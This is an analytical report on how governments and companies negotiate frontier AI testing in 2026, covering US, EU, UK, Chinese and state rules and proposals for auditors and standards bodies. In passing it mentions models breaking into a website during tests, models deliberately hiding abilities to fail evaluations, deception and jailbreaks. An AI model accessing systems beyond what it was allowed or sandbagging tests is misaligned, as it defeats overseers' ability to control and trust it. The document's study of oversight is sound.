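The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence for releasing models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give Fable 5 to foreigners. The order did not prevent this because it left agencies' other legal powers unchanged, and Commerce used export law.

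The 30-day window was itself negotiated. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis from a Washington lobbying firm, a May draft allowed up to 90 days and some industry officials wanted 14. PPC Land reported that Trump had planned to sign the stricter version but held off after industry and David Sacks objected. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) used the shorter window as its main example of how the order had softened.

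None of the three figures seems to be based on an estimate of how long testing takes. Thirty days is plenty for a run on UK AISI's Zero Energy range, where GPT-6 Astra needed a median of less than two days. But it is far too short for building a new range, which took five months, or for repeating the laboratory trial with 153 novices, which ran from June to August.

### A framework that outsiders cannot read

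Officials and companies negotiated the details over the summer. The Default State's *Washington Wants Frontier AI Standards Without Frontier AI Laws*, a newsletter article summarising Financial Times and Reuters reports, lists benchmarks, review times, and who could use the models in the United States and abroad as the subjects in early July. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before officials finished it at the start of August, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). 高 (2026) reports in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* that more than ten companies sent people to the White House on 4 August to go through it.

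The White House then chose not to publish the framework. Only participating companies would get the details, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that it was unclear whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Outsiders know about the framework from people who attended or heard about the meetings. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that it covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and present a national security risk. A source told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either term. Developers should submit a version close to the one they plan to launch, and officials from several agencies review it. The company's own staff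 would have limited access to the model during the review, which would be a real constraint because companies often use new models internally well before releasing them.

The framework has a test and some of its conditions, but no known pass mark. 高 wrote that the National Cyber Director, the Treasury secretary and the Commerce secretary were leading the work jointly, so a developer that satisfied one of them could not be sure of satisfying the other two.

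Leaving out open-weight models is odd on security grounds, because nobody can recall them once they are released, so only a check before release can work. But the open-weight models that worry Washington most come from Chinese companies, which would be unlikely to hand them to the NSA. The exclusion matters more for American open-weight developers, some of whom told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

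On 9 September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework. The 28 organisations that signed it ranged from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that officials might need to withhold some parts, but argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies would invite regulatory capture, in which an industry steers its regulator. They also pointed out that Congress could not easily write a law without seeing what the administration had already agreed.

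There is a decent case for keeping the benchmark secret, because a developer that knew the threshold could aim just below it. That reason hardly applies to the definition of a covered model, the length of the review or the name of the person who signs off on it. The order did not classify the framework, but a White House official told Axios that the administration did not have to broadcast it just because it was unclassified.

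### The September Accord and its deadlines

On 29 September six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", usually called the White House Accord. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, give oversight staff enough authority to act, bring in outside assessors, and have an independent board committee review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and announced no means of enforcing it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it a start.

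The task force of senior officials overseeing the next steps adopted its charter on 15 October, beginning a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). That period ends on 12 February 2027. The task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, on biosecurity and dual-use applications, and on control of models, but did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

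Its leaders also warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents, apparently without saying how many hours or days would count as a delay. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system through which developers give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The system could be one of the more useful results of the process. In June, Amazon's findings reached the White House because its chief executive happened to have a call booked about something else.

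The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies and the task force agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives them:

| Date | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house group to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Sign up an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
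| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

These deadlines are for setting things up. A company meets the second deadline by signing a contract, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The "minimum internal standards" might also be six different sets of standards, since the published terms do not describe a common set. The working group on the Accord could still produce one before the end of January.

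The controls also address models' own unexpected actions, rather than jailbreaks, in which a criminal might talk a model into helping. According to the White House statement, which Reuters reported and The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* carried, their purpose is to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That describes a model breaking into a website during a test, as several had done that year. SpaceX could meet every deadline without making Grok any harder to jailbreak, unless its auditor chose to check for jailbreaks.

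### California and New York

State laws are binding, but they mostly enforce promises that the companies write themselves.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a summary of their assessments when they release a new frontier model. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if the model could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage.

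Those figures are precise, but they describe the harm rather than the model's capabilities. Nobody has a way to convert a model's test score into a probability of 50 deaths, so each company has to choose a capability threshold as a proxy. Two companies could choose very different thresholds and both comply.

The law's reporting rule has a similar gap. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But a jailbreak that a researcher finds before anyone is hurt generally does not count as a critical safety incident. Even the theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. Anthropic would probably not have had to report what Amazon found in Fable 5.

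New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's approach, with a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The version legislators first passed would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That rule didn't set a numerical threshold either, but it would have let the state treat an unsafe release as a violation in itself. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the rule.

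Trump has tried to discourage state laws like these, and in December 2025 he ordered the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered too burdensome. A bill that would suspend conflicting state laws for three years has stalled in the House, according to Enterprise DNA. According to 高, OpenAI wants California, New York and Illinois to adopt similar laws, which Congress could then make national. Anthropic opposes overriding state laws unless the federal replacement is at least as strong.

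### The European Union

The EU has the strongest legal powers outside China. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and adequately protect the models and their infrastructure. These duties have applied since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

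The European Commission can demand information, test a model itself, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. No American or British testing body has any of those powers. The AI Act sets no thresholds for attack success rate, the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, or false positives. It calls for evaluation with "standardised protocols" that reflect the state of the art, although developers and testers have not yet agreed on a protocol for most of these measurements.

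A Code of Practice from July 2025 fills in some of the detail. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. The code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident, from two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

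Each signatory still makes the most important decision itself, setting its own risk levels and explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The code normally requires independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searches and finds nobody qualified. Evaluators should get "appropriate" access, a term the code does not define. One company could let them send prompts to the finished product while another let them examine the model's internal activity, and both could call that access appropriate. The second company's evaluators would probably find more problems, making that company look worse.

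The Act formally provides for negotiation. Before requiring a developer to act, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue". If the developer offers commitments that would deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. This resembles what happened to Anthropic in June, but is better because the commitments would have legal force and the developer would know from the start which law the officials were using.

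### Britain

UK AISI probably does the most informative public testing of any government body, but it has the least formal power. No British law requires a developer to share a model before release or to fix what the institute finds. When the institute concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra's performance supported OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating, British officials could warn the public and British companies but could not delay the model's release.

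The British institute's influence depends on developers wanting its advice and other governments using its work. The American institute planned from the start to draw on that work. In August 2024, according to longform.social, it said it would work closely with its British counterpart in suggesting safety improvements to Anthropic and OpenAI. Britain's position became less certain once Washington kept its framework private, since the government has not said whether it will get early access to covered models.

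### China's numeric pass marks

China has set numerical requirements for AI safety. In February 2024 its national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published TC260-003, which set security requirements for generative AI services. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced it on 1 November 2025 and kept the same approach. The standard is formally a recommendation, but providers must pass an assessment based on it to register a public service with the internet regulator, so in practice most have little choice but to follow it.

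| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

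The last two rows deserve more attention abroad because, unlike FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, they set separate limits on harmful answers and false positives.

But the tests measure the wrong risks for judging a frontier model's security. The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern "core socialist values" and include inciting subversion of the state, damaging the country's image, terrorism and violence. Nine concern discrimination, and most of the rest cover commercial misconduct and violations of other people's rights, such as privacy. None is about hacking or building a weapon. The 2024 document did tell providers to watch for malware and for biological and chemical weapons, but it set no test or numerical requirement for either.

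The refusal test also uses questions and does not require anyone to make a determined attempt to break the model's safeguards. Grok 4.5, the easiest model to jailbreak in FAR.AI's July tests, would do well on such a test. Without a jailbreak, it gave harmful help on only about 4% of FAR.AI's requests, which is within a 5% allowance.

The numbers are also less uniform than they look. Providers build their own question banks, so a company can pass more easily by writing easier questions, although officials can test the service themselves. A service that answers exactly 15 of the 300 questions wrongly passes, but with such a small sample, its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. That difference may not matter much to anyone outside China if the failure is an insult to the government, but even 3% would be far too high for instructions on spreading a pathogen.

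### Why governments negotiate

The simplest explanation for case-by-case negotiation in the United States is that Congress has not passed a law. CAISI cannot require a developer to hand over a model, and an official who wants to stop a release has to persuade the company or use a law written for another purpose. According to Duball, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters in September that technology had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". The EU's experience suggests that a statute would solve only part of the problem, because developers under the EU's law still decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

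The administration also prefers voluntary terms. The June order opens by refusing to stifle innovation through "overly burdensome regulation". When Trump put off signing the earlier draft on 21 May, he said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). He still opposed federal legislation after the Accord. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised the June order (Fortune, 2026), though Anthropic has asked for stricter rules, with mandatory tests and a government power to block dangerous models.

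Voluntary terms are not always lighter than legal requirements. Officials approved the first customers for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 one by one, for example. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" in private, and that it was more arbitrary than anything under President Biden.

Officials and developers bargain partly because each needs the other. CAISI and UK AISI see unreleased models only because developers share them, and a tester that announced a strict pass mark might get less cooperation from the next company, though no developer is publicly known to have threatened to withhold access. Officials have leverage too. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has said that once the White House decides a model is a national security risk, the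 company cannot realistically refuse its requests. Federal contracts add to the pressure. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that technology companies were pitching safety ideas to keep that money. Both sides would lose some leverage under a published rule, so neither has much reason to hurry one along.

Companies also know more about their models than officials do. Trump gave this as a reason for relying on them, saying it was "very hard" for outsiders to get into such complex systems. Three developers commented on the draft framework before anyone else saw it, which also suggests that officials depend on companies' knowledge. But how much officials know depends partly on how much governments choose to spend on expertise. UK AISI's large technical team has found jailbreaks that developers had missed.

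Secret intelligence is a better reason for some private talks. If the NSA knows that a foreign group is trying to automate a particular kind of attack, it may want to test models for that capability without revealing how it found out. Officials could still publish the ordinary requirements and keep one classified test for cases like this. The June order does roughly the reverse, since it deliberately classifies the benchmark and everything around it is kept private by choice.

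A regulator publishing a cyber pass mark today would have to choose among measures that can rank the same models differently, and use cyber ranges that the best models have already beaten. These problems are a good reason to be modest about the first pass mark, but they hardly justify keeping the procedure secret.

The pace of releases makes the problem worse. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. China took about 20 months to turn its 2024 document into a national standard in force. That delay was tolerable because whether an answer insults the state does not depend on how capable the model is. A cyber test does measure capability, and UK AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber task models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate it would have grown about 19-fold in 20 months, and a pass mark based on the first month's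 models would have been useless well before it became law.

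## Who could set and run common tests

A pass mark that goes out of date within months needs an institution that can keep revising it. In 2026, companies, researchers and members of Congress proposed several such institutions. The proposals differ on who should write and run the tests, who pays, how much the testers see, and what happens to a developer whose model fails.

| Design | Who writes the test | Who runs it | Who pays | Testers' access | Cost of failing |
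|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry consensus | Developers together | Each developer, or an assessor it hires | Developers | Whatever the developer allows | Damage to reputation, or loss of a certificate |
| Industry-funded standards body | The body, at first in consultation with developers | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Mostly developers | The model, up to 30 days before release | Nothing at first, later exclusion from the US market |
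| Federal hazard scale with resident examiners | Federal agencies | Federal examiners based inside companies | Not specified | Full access to facilities and models | Specified only for defence work |
| Mandatory government testing | Government, drawing on industry practice | Government, on top of company and outside tests | Not specified | Enough to probe dangerous abilities | From extra safeguards to limits on computing power |
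| Licensed private auditors | The developer writes its own framework | An auditor with a government licence | The developer | Unredacted records | Fines, and possibly a block on release |

Mitch and colleagues studied seven US security regimes for RAND and found that a regime needs an organisation with authority and skilled staff, clear requirements, a way to check compliance, and penalties or rewards that make compliance worthwhile. Regimes that neglected any of these had more gaps in security. Each design in the table is weak in at least one of these areas.

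### Standards agreed among companies

The large developers could agree on tests through the Frontier Model Forum, which has already proposed a common scale for jailbreak severity. Its executive director told a House subcommittee that the Forum's core mission is to bring these developers together on safety and security (Meserole, 2026). AI companies made a similar proposal at the G7 summit, asking governments to share some oversight with them through a common standards-setting framework, according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026).

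Companies could start without waiting for a law, and they know their own systems best. Mitch and colleagues add that firms may follow rules more faithfully if they helped write them. But a voluntary consortium tends to set easy requirements, because demanding ones would drive members away.

SaferAI's comparison of safety frameworks showed that companies have good governance practices to share but no good threshold. A consortium of companies would therefore have to invent a pass mark for its own members. A company with weak safeguards could also decline to join.

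Brookings recommends accepting the companies' offer if governments and civil society join the process and the results are enforceable. Others don't want companies to have a deciding role at all. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked Congress to have the government set binding standards and to make independent audits mandatory. The coalition's main complaint was that companies decide how much voluntary commitments cover. FAR.AI, which produced the July leaderboard, signed the letter. It has direct experience of the problem, although mandatory testing would also bring more work to organisations like it.

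### Industry money under federal supervision

In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a separate standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Brokers pay for FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

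The new body would choose a set of benchmarks and decide what scores make a model "Frontier-class". Developers would share each such model up to 30 days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other fields. It could also look for signs of deception and for attempts by the model to bypass its guardrails. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help with national security tests. Developers would take part voluntarily until the protocol had proved "effective and robust". After that, a model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

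Hassabis suggests revising the tests perhaps every quarter at first and dropping any that have become too easy for models. At the pace UK AISI estimated in February, the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete grows by about half every three months, so quarterly revision might just keep up. The body would at first consult the leading labs when developing its tests, and later build secret tests of its own.

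Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) called Hassabis's plan politically astute because it starts out voluntary and the Trump administration has repeatedly said it does not want a licensing regime. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis hoped to have the body working before the end of the year and said the noises from the administration were "very positive".

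The plan does not specify who decides whether the protocol has been shown to work. Any developer that expected to fail would have reason to argue that the protocol was still unproven. Congress could avoid that argument by fixing a date, or by setting a condition that outsiders can check, such as two separate teams reaching the same verdict on nine out of ten models.

Large companies might also capture the body, since they would pay for it and help design its first tests. They could favour tests that their own safeguards already pass, or procedures so elaborate that newcomers could not afford them. Hassabis would put independent technical experts and open-source representatives on the board, but he does not say how many seats they would hold. He also does not say whether a company could cut its contribution after a bad result. A compulsory levy at a rate fixed by law would prevent this.

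FINRA's history shows another risk. Its examiners visited Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years while he ran an enormous fraud from the firm's investment advisory side, which FINRA regarded as outside its authority. A body that tests only models about to go on sale could likewise miss what a developer's unreleased models are doing. Several of the incidents in 2026 involved unreleased models.

Smaller firms worry about cost. Hassabis would exempt any model below the frontier, and so most startups and universities. For a small company that does reach the frontier, the cost depends largely on who pays to build the tests. Running them can be cheap, since twelve runs on the Zero Energy range cost about $2,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median of $168. But building the range took five months. A shared body would pay for that once, while a company that had to commission its own range would bear the full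 cost. If a range cost $5 million, that would be 1% of a year's revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.01% for one earning $50 billion.

### A federal rulebook and resident examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy paper, criticises the lack of a common standard for measuring AI. It proposes that NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies together define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would check them against real incidents and publish them within six months.

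This scale is modeled on the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels used in laboratories. The nuclear categories depend largely on how much radioactive material a site holds, which inspectors can measure. Nobody can measure an AI model's danger that way, so the agencies would have to define their levels by test results. They would then face the same choices of baseline, elicitation and certainty as every other tester. Six months is probably enough time to produce a usable first version, but not to settle those choices.

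Teams of federal examiners would then work inside the companies that build the most advanced models, with full access to their facilities and models. They would review safeguards during development to check that they match each model's risk and protect it from theft and misuse. Being on site, they could also catch a model misbehaving in training or internal use. They would not oversee content moderation or business decisions.

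The paper is much vaguer about penalties. Companies that supply AI for high-risk military and intelligence work could face civil liability if they knowingly concealed serious risks or misrepresented a system's safety. For an ordinary commercial model, the examiners would make sure the company follows the standards, but the paper gives them no explicit power to stop a release.

The draft SAFE AI Act would supply that power. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it would also put government evaluators inside companies to test models before both internal and public use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Two Democrats and a Republican released the draft, the only one of the three leading bills with support from both parties.

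Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. At UK AISI's estimated pace, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow about 14-fold in that time. But the commerce secretary's emergency power to halt a model would begin almost immediately. For more than a year, officials could halt a model without having a published standard for when to do so, roughly as they could with Fable 5.

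### Testing as a condition of release

Microsoft wants the law to require government testing of the most advanced models before release. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, describes three layers of testing: by the company, by qualified outsiders, and by the government for the most consequential risks. Governments would set the standards, drawing on methods that industry already uses, and would keep the final say over important decisions. Third Way, a centre-left think tank, made a similar case in August in *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), which argued that the United States has long regulated products that could affect Americans' health and safety, and that dangerous cyber abilities are no longer theoretical.

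A duty to take a test is weaker than a duty to pass it. Microsoft would set out in advance how officials could respond, from requesting more information or safeguards to restricting computing power. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants something closer to the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) describes his preferred agency as able to block a release from its first day. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced, would go further and require approval before any advanced model is released.

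A graduated response suits a result that is worrying but uncertain. It also leaves more to negotiate, so two companies with the same score could end up with different conditions. Microsoft has commercial interests here too. It sells other developers' models as well as its own, so a rule limited to the strongest models might affect its suppliers and rivals more than Microsoft itself.

The government may not be able to hire enough qualified people to do this work. Placing ten examiners at each of the six companies that signed the White House Accord would take 60 people. By comparison, UK AISI has a little over 100 technical staff for everything it does. Many of the best candidates already work for the companies they would examine, usually for much higher pay.

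OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for a federal framework published on 2 June, has a similar problem. It relies on severe-risk evaluations, outside audits and conditions on what federal agencies may buy. In a marked-up critique, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that these depend on evaluation methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist, and that the plan describes in single sentences what would take several years to build. Conditions on federal purchases would at least need no new statute, but as Mitch and colleagues point out, they bind only companies that want the government's business.

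### What went wrong in other industries

The seven regimes in the RAND study include those for the chemical, health care and nuclear industries. All three have had federal security rules for years, and their failures are useful warnings.

The Department of Homeland Security began regulating chemical plants in 2007 to keep terrorists from attacking or stealing from them. Companies reported what they held, the department sorted the riskier sites into four tiers, and each site wrote a security plan for the department to approve and inspect. The department fell behind, and in 2013 GAO estimated that it would need another seven to nine years to work through about 3,100 plans. That April an explosion at a fertiliser company in West, Texas, killed 15 people. The company had never reported its ammonium nitrate to the department. Officials later sped up their reviews considerably, but Congress let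 the programme's legal authority lapse in July 2023.

An AI regulator could likewise fall behind if it had to approve a long written plan for every model, or overlook developers that never came forward. Regulators can find some of those developers through the companies that sell them computing power, and Microsoft wants those companies to identify customers who obtain it on a frontier scale.

In health care, the audits were weak. Federal rules require hospitals and insurers to protect electronic patient records but leave them considerable freedom over how. In 2024 the health department's inspector general reported that the office enforcing the rules had covered only 8 of 180 requirements in its audits, and that none of the eight concerned physical or technical security. A hospital could have passed with its patient records badly exposed. An auditor of an AI company would make the same mistake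 by checking that it had a safety committee and a published framework but never attacking the model.

Nuclear security comes closest to what RAND's security levels for AI would need. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines the kind of attack a plant must be able to defeat, keeps the details secret, and stages mock assaults to test whether the guards can defeat them. In 2004 the industry's trade association hired a security company, Wackenhut, to supply the mock attackers. Wackenhut also supplied the guards at about half the plants, and GAO questioned whether the company could test its own guards independently.

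The commission also bases inspectors permanently at each plant, much as the unsigned framework would do at AI companies. In 2007 it received a tip that guards at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania were sleeping on duty. It passed the tip to the plant's owner, which found no evidence, but a guard's video later showed colleagues asleep. Having inspectors on site did not help, because the commission left the investigation to the company. An AI regulator could copy one good feature of the commission's funding, which is that plant owners pay fees that cover most of its budget but do not choose their inspectors.

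### Private auditors with a government licence

Licensing private auditors would ease the shortage of government staff. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would have the Commerce Department license "independent verification organizations", according to a summary of the July text by Rep. Trahan's office (2026). Each very large developer would have to hire one to judge whether its framework and safeguards reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Breaches of the bill's reporting rules could cost a developer up to $1 million per violation per day.

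The bill scales its duties to a developer's size, so smaller firms avoid the heaviest ones. But according to Hashim and colleagues, even the revised bill contains no binding federal safety standards. Without them, one auditor might accept a level of risk that another would reject, and a developer could seek out the more lenient auditor.

Auditors have a financial reason to go easy on developers that pay them. If an auditor's only clients are three frontier developers paying equal fees, failing one could cost it a third of its income. Large accounting firms sometimes go easy on an important client even though they have thousands of others, and frontier AI auditors will have only a handful of potential clients.

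An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how large this effect can be. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found that under the usual arrangement, auditors reported 7% of factories over the limit for particles in the air, when the true share was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. Those auditors reported much more honestly, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

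Measuring smoke is simpler than testing a model, and American AI auditors may be more careful of their reputations, but Congress could still copy all three changes at little cost. Developers would pay into a common fund, the regulator would choose each auditor, and a government team would repeat a sample of the tests. According to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, the July version of the FRONTIER Act relied on an annual GAO report on whether auditors remain independent of the companies they audit, which is a weaker safeguard.

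Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) proposes that the federal government first set binding standards and check compliance with its own examiners. Accredited private verifiers would join only once their market was strong enough to resist capture. This order seems safer, because experienced government examiners could recognise a poor private audit. But it would leave the government short of help in the years when it has the fewest skilled staff.

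### What testers need to see

Whoever runs the tests, the results will be unreliable if the testers have too little access. How much they need depends on the question.

| Question | Access it takes | What goes wrong with less |
|---|---|---|
| How hard are the safeguards to get past? | The finished product, with permission to attack it repeatedly | The company may suspend the testers' account before they finish |
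| What could the model do if every safeguard failed? | The model with safeguards off, good tools and a large budget | Testers mistake refusals for inability |
| Is the model hiding an ability? | Permission to train it briefly and study its internal activity | A deliberate failure looks like a real one |
| Is the tested model the one on sale? | Records of its weights and settings, and repeat tests after launch | A company can submit a stricter version |
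| Could a thief copy the weights? | Security designs, interviews with staff and permission to attempt a theft | Testers see only the controls that exist on paper |

Testers also need enough time and capacity. Showing that a jailbreak rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent trials without a success. At 1,000 requests a day, that would take an entire 30-day review. Twelve runs on Zero Energy at GPT-6 Astra's median time would take three weeks if testers had to do them one at a time. A rule that grants 30 days without setting how many requests testers can send, or how many runs they can do at once, could leave them unable to finish.

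The designs differ widely in the access they would give. Full access for resident examiners would cover every row of the table. Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would "share models" with the standards body, which could mean anything from providing a login to handing over the weights. The FRONTIER Act's auditors would see unredacted material, but they could not learn from documents alone how a model responds to an attack.

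Testers can reduce the risk of a leak by working on the developer's machines, so the weights never leave them. But the developer may then be able to record the secret test prompts and train its next model on them. A regulator could forbid this and inspect the logs, or run the most sensitive tests on isolated government hardware, which would need protection as good as the developer's.

Finally, testers have to be free to report a bad result without losing access. A legal right of access would let a tester who failed one model still examine the next.

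### Open-weight models, foreign developers and rival tests

Hassabis would apply his framework to frontier models from any country, open or closed. The US government can enforce a testing rule on a foreign company that sells access to a closed model by barring the company from the US market. It has much less control over a model that anyone can download. Officials could stop American cloud companies from hosting an open-weight model that failed the tests, but an attacker who had already downloaded it would still have a copy.

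An open-weight model is easier to test than a closed one because nobody needs the developer's permission once the weights are public, but by then the results can no longer change the release.

A mandatory test would therefore burden American open-weight developers more than their Chinese rivals. That is hard to justify if a Chinese model with the same abilities is already available. But if the American model is well ahead of every other open model, blocking its release could significantly delay open access to its abilities.

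Microsoft suggests repairing the systems that attackers could target in the time between a frontier breakthrough and its wider spread. On one of UK AISI's ranges, open-weight models were about seven months behind the leading models. If that gap held, a closed model's result would give hospitals and banks about seven months' notice that anyone might be able to download a model with similar abilities.

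Developers could also face a different test in every large market. Axios reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has proposed an American-led forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under Microsoft's proposal, which would rely less on new institutions, governments would agree on compatible test specifications and qualifications for testers, hold joint exercises, and accept each other's assessments where the methods are equivalent.

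Governments may find it easier to share test results than to agree on what counts as a pass. Britain and the United States could accept the same measurements from one cyber range and still set different pass marks, because they may tolerate different amounts of risk. A developer would then go through the test only once. Sharing would be harder for tests that rely on secret intelligence, and impossible where the tests measure different things, as a cyber range and China's content tests do.

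The United States might not end up with a single test either. According to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three leading bills in Congress would override stronger state laws. The September coalition letter also asked Congress to preserve the states' right to go further. California could therefore still add its own test.

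## Turning test results into consistent decisions

Even with a shared test, officials could treat two companies with the same score differently unless someone decides in advance which results lead to which actions. In June, nobody had done this. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who wrote that the order against Fable 5 was "not based on any formal testing process or agreed-upon thresholds". The classified cyber benchmark that Trump had requested ten days before the order was almost certainly unfinished.

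### When a rule is worth its cost

A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, while a law against driving at an unreasonable speed leaves a police officer or a judge to decide what is unreasonable. Legal scholars call the second kind a "standard", but in AI policy that word usually means a published test, so "judgement" is clearer.

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, explains the difference mainly by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, whereas officials exercising judgement supply the content afterwards. A rule costs more to write because someone has to study the problem first. Judgement costs more in each case, because the company has to guess what officials will accept and the officials then have to work it out. Rules therefore pay off when similar cases recur:

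cases needed = cost of writing the rule ÷ (cost of judging one case − cost of applying the rule to it)

Suppose writing a jailbreak rule costs $20 million, settling one case through talks costs everyone involved $3 million, and applying the rule to a case costs $500,000. The rule pays for itself after eight cases. If it also needs a $5 million revision every quarter, it must be applied to two more cases per quarter to cover that.

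Those costs are hypothetical, but frontier AI probably produces enough cases to justify fixed rules. Anthropic alone released three versions of Fable between June and November, and researchers can report many jailbreaks of each. True emergencies are rarer and vary more, so case-by-case judgement suits them better.

Kaplow also separates when a requirement is set from how detailed it is. A rule set in advance can have twenty conditions, while an official using judgement may look at only one fact. The objection that AI is too complicated for rules therefore applies mostly to short rules.

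Companies can also look up a rule before they act. A developer that knows which attack success rate would trigger a repair deadline can fix its safeguards before launch. When the response is negotiated case by case, the developer may gain more by exaggerating the cost of repairs than by making them early. Only the developer knows the true cost, and officials may ask for less if it convinces them that the cost is ruinous.

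### Where officials can't measure the result

A rule can work without a pass mark. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes three things a regulator can require of firms: a particular technology, a particular result, or a planning process that each firm carries out itself. Requiring a result works if officials can measure it cheaply. Requiring a technology works if firms are similar and change slowly. If neither condition holds, requiring good planning may be the best option.

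Frontier AI needs a mixture of limits and required processes. Officials can set a limit on how often prepared attacks get past a model's safeguards, because they can measure that rate. For theft of the weights, they would have to require developers to follow a process, because they can't measure whether a hostile state could steal them, and developers' systems differ and keep changing.

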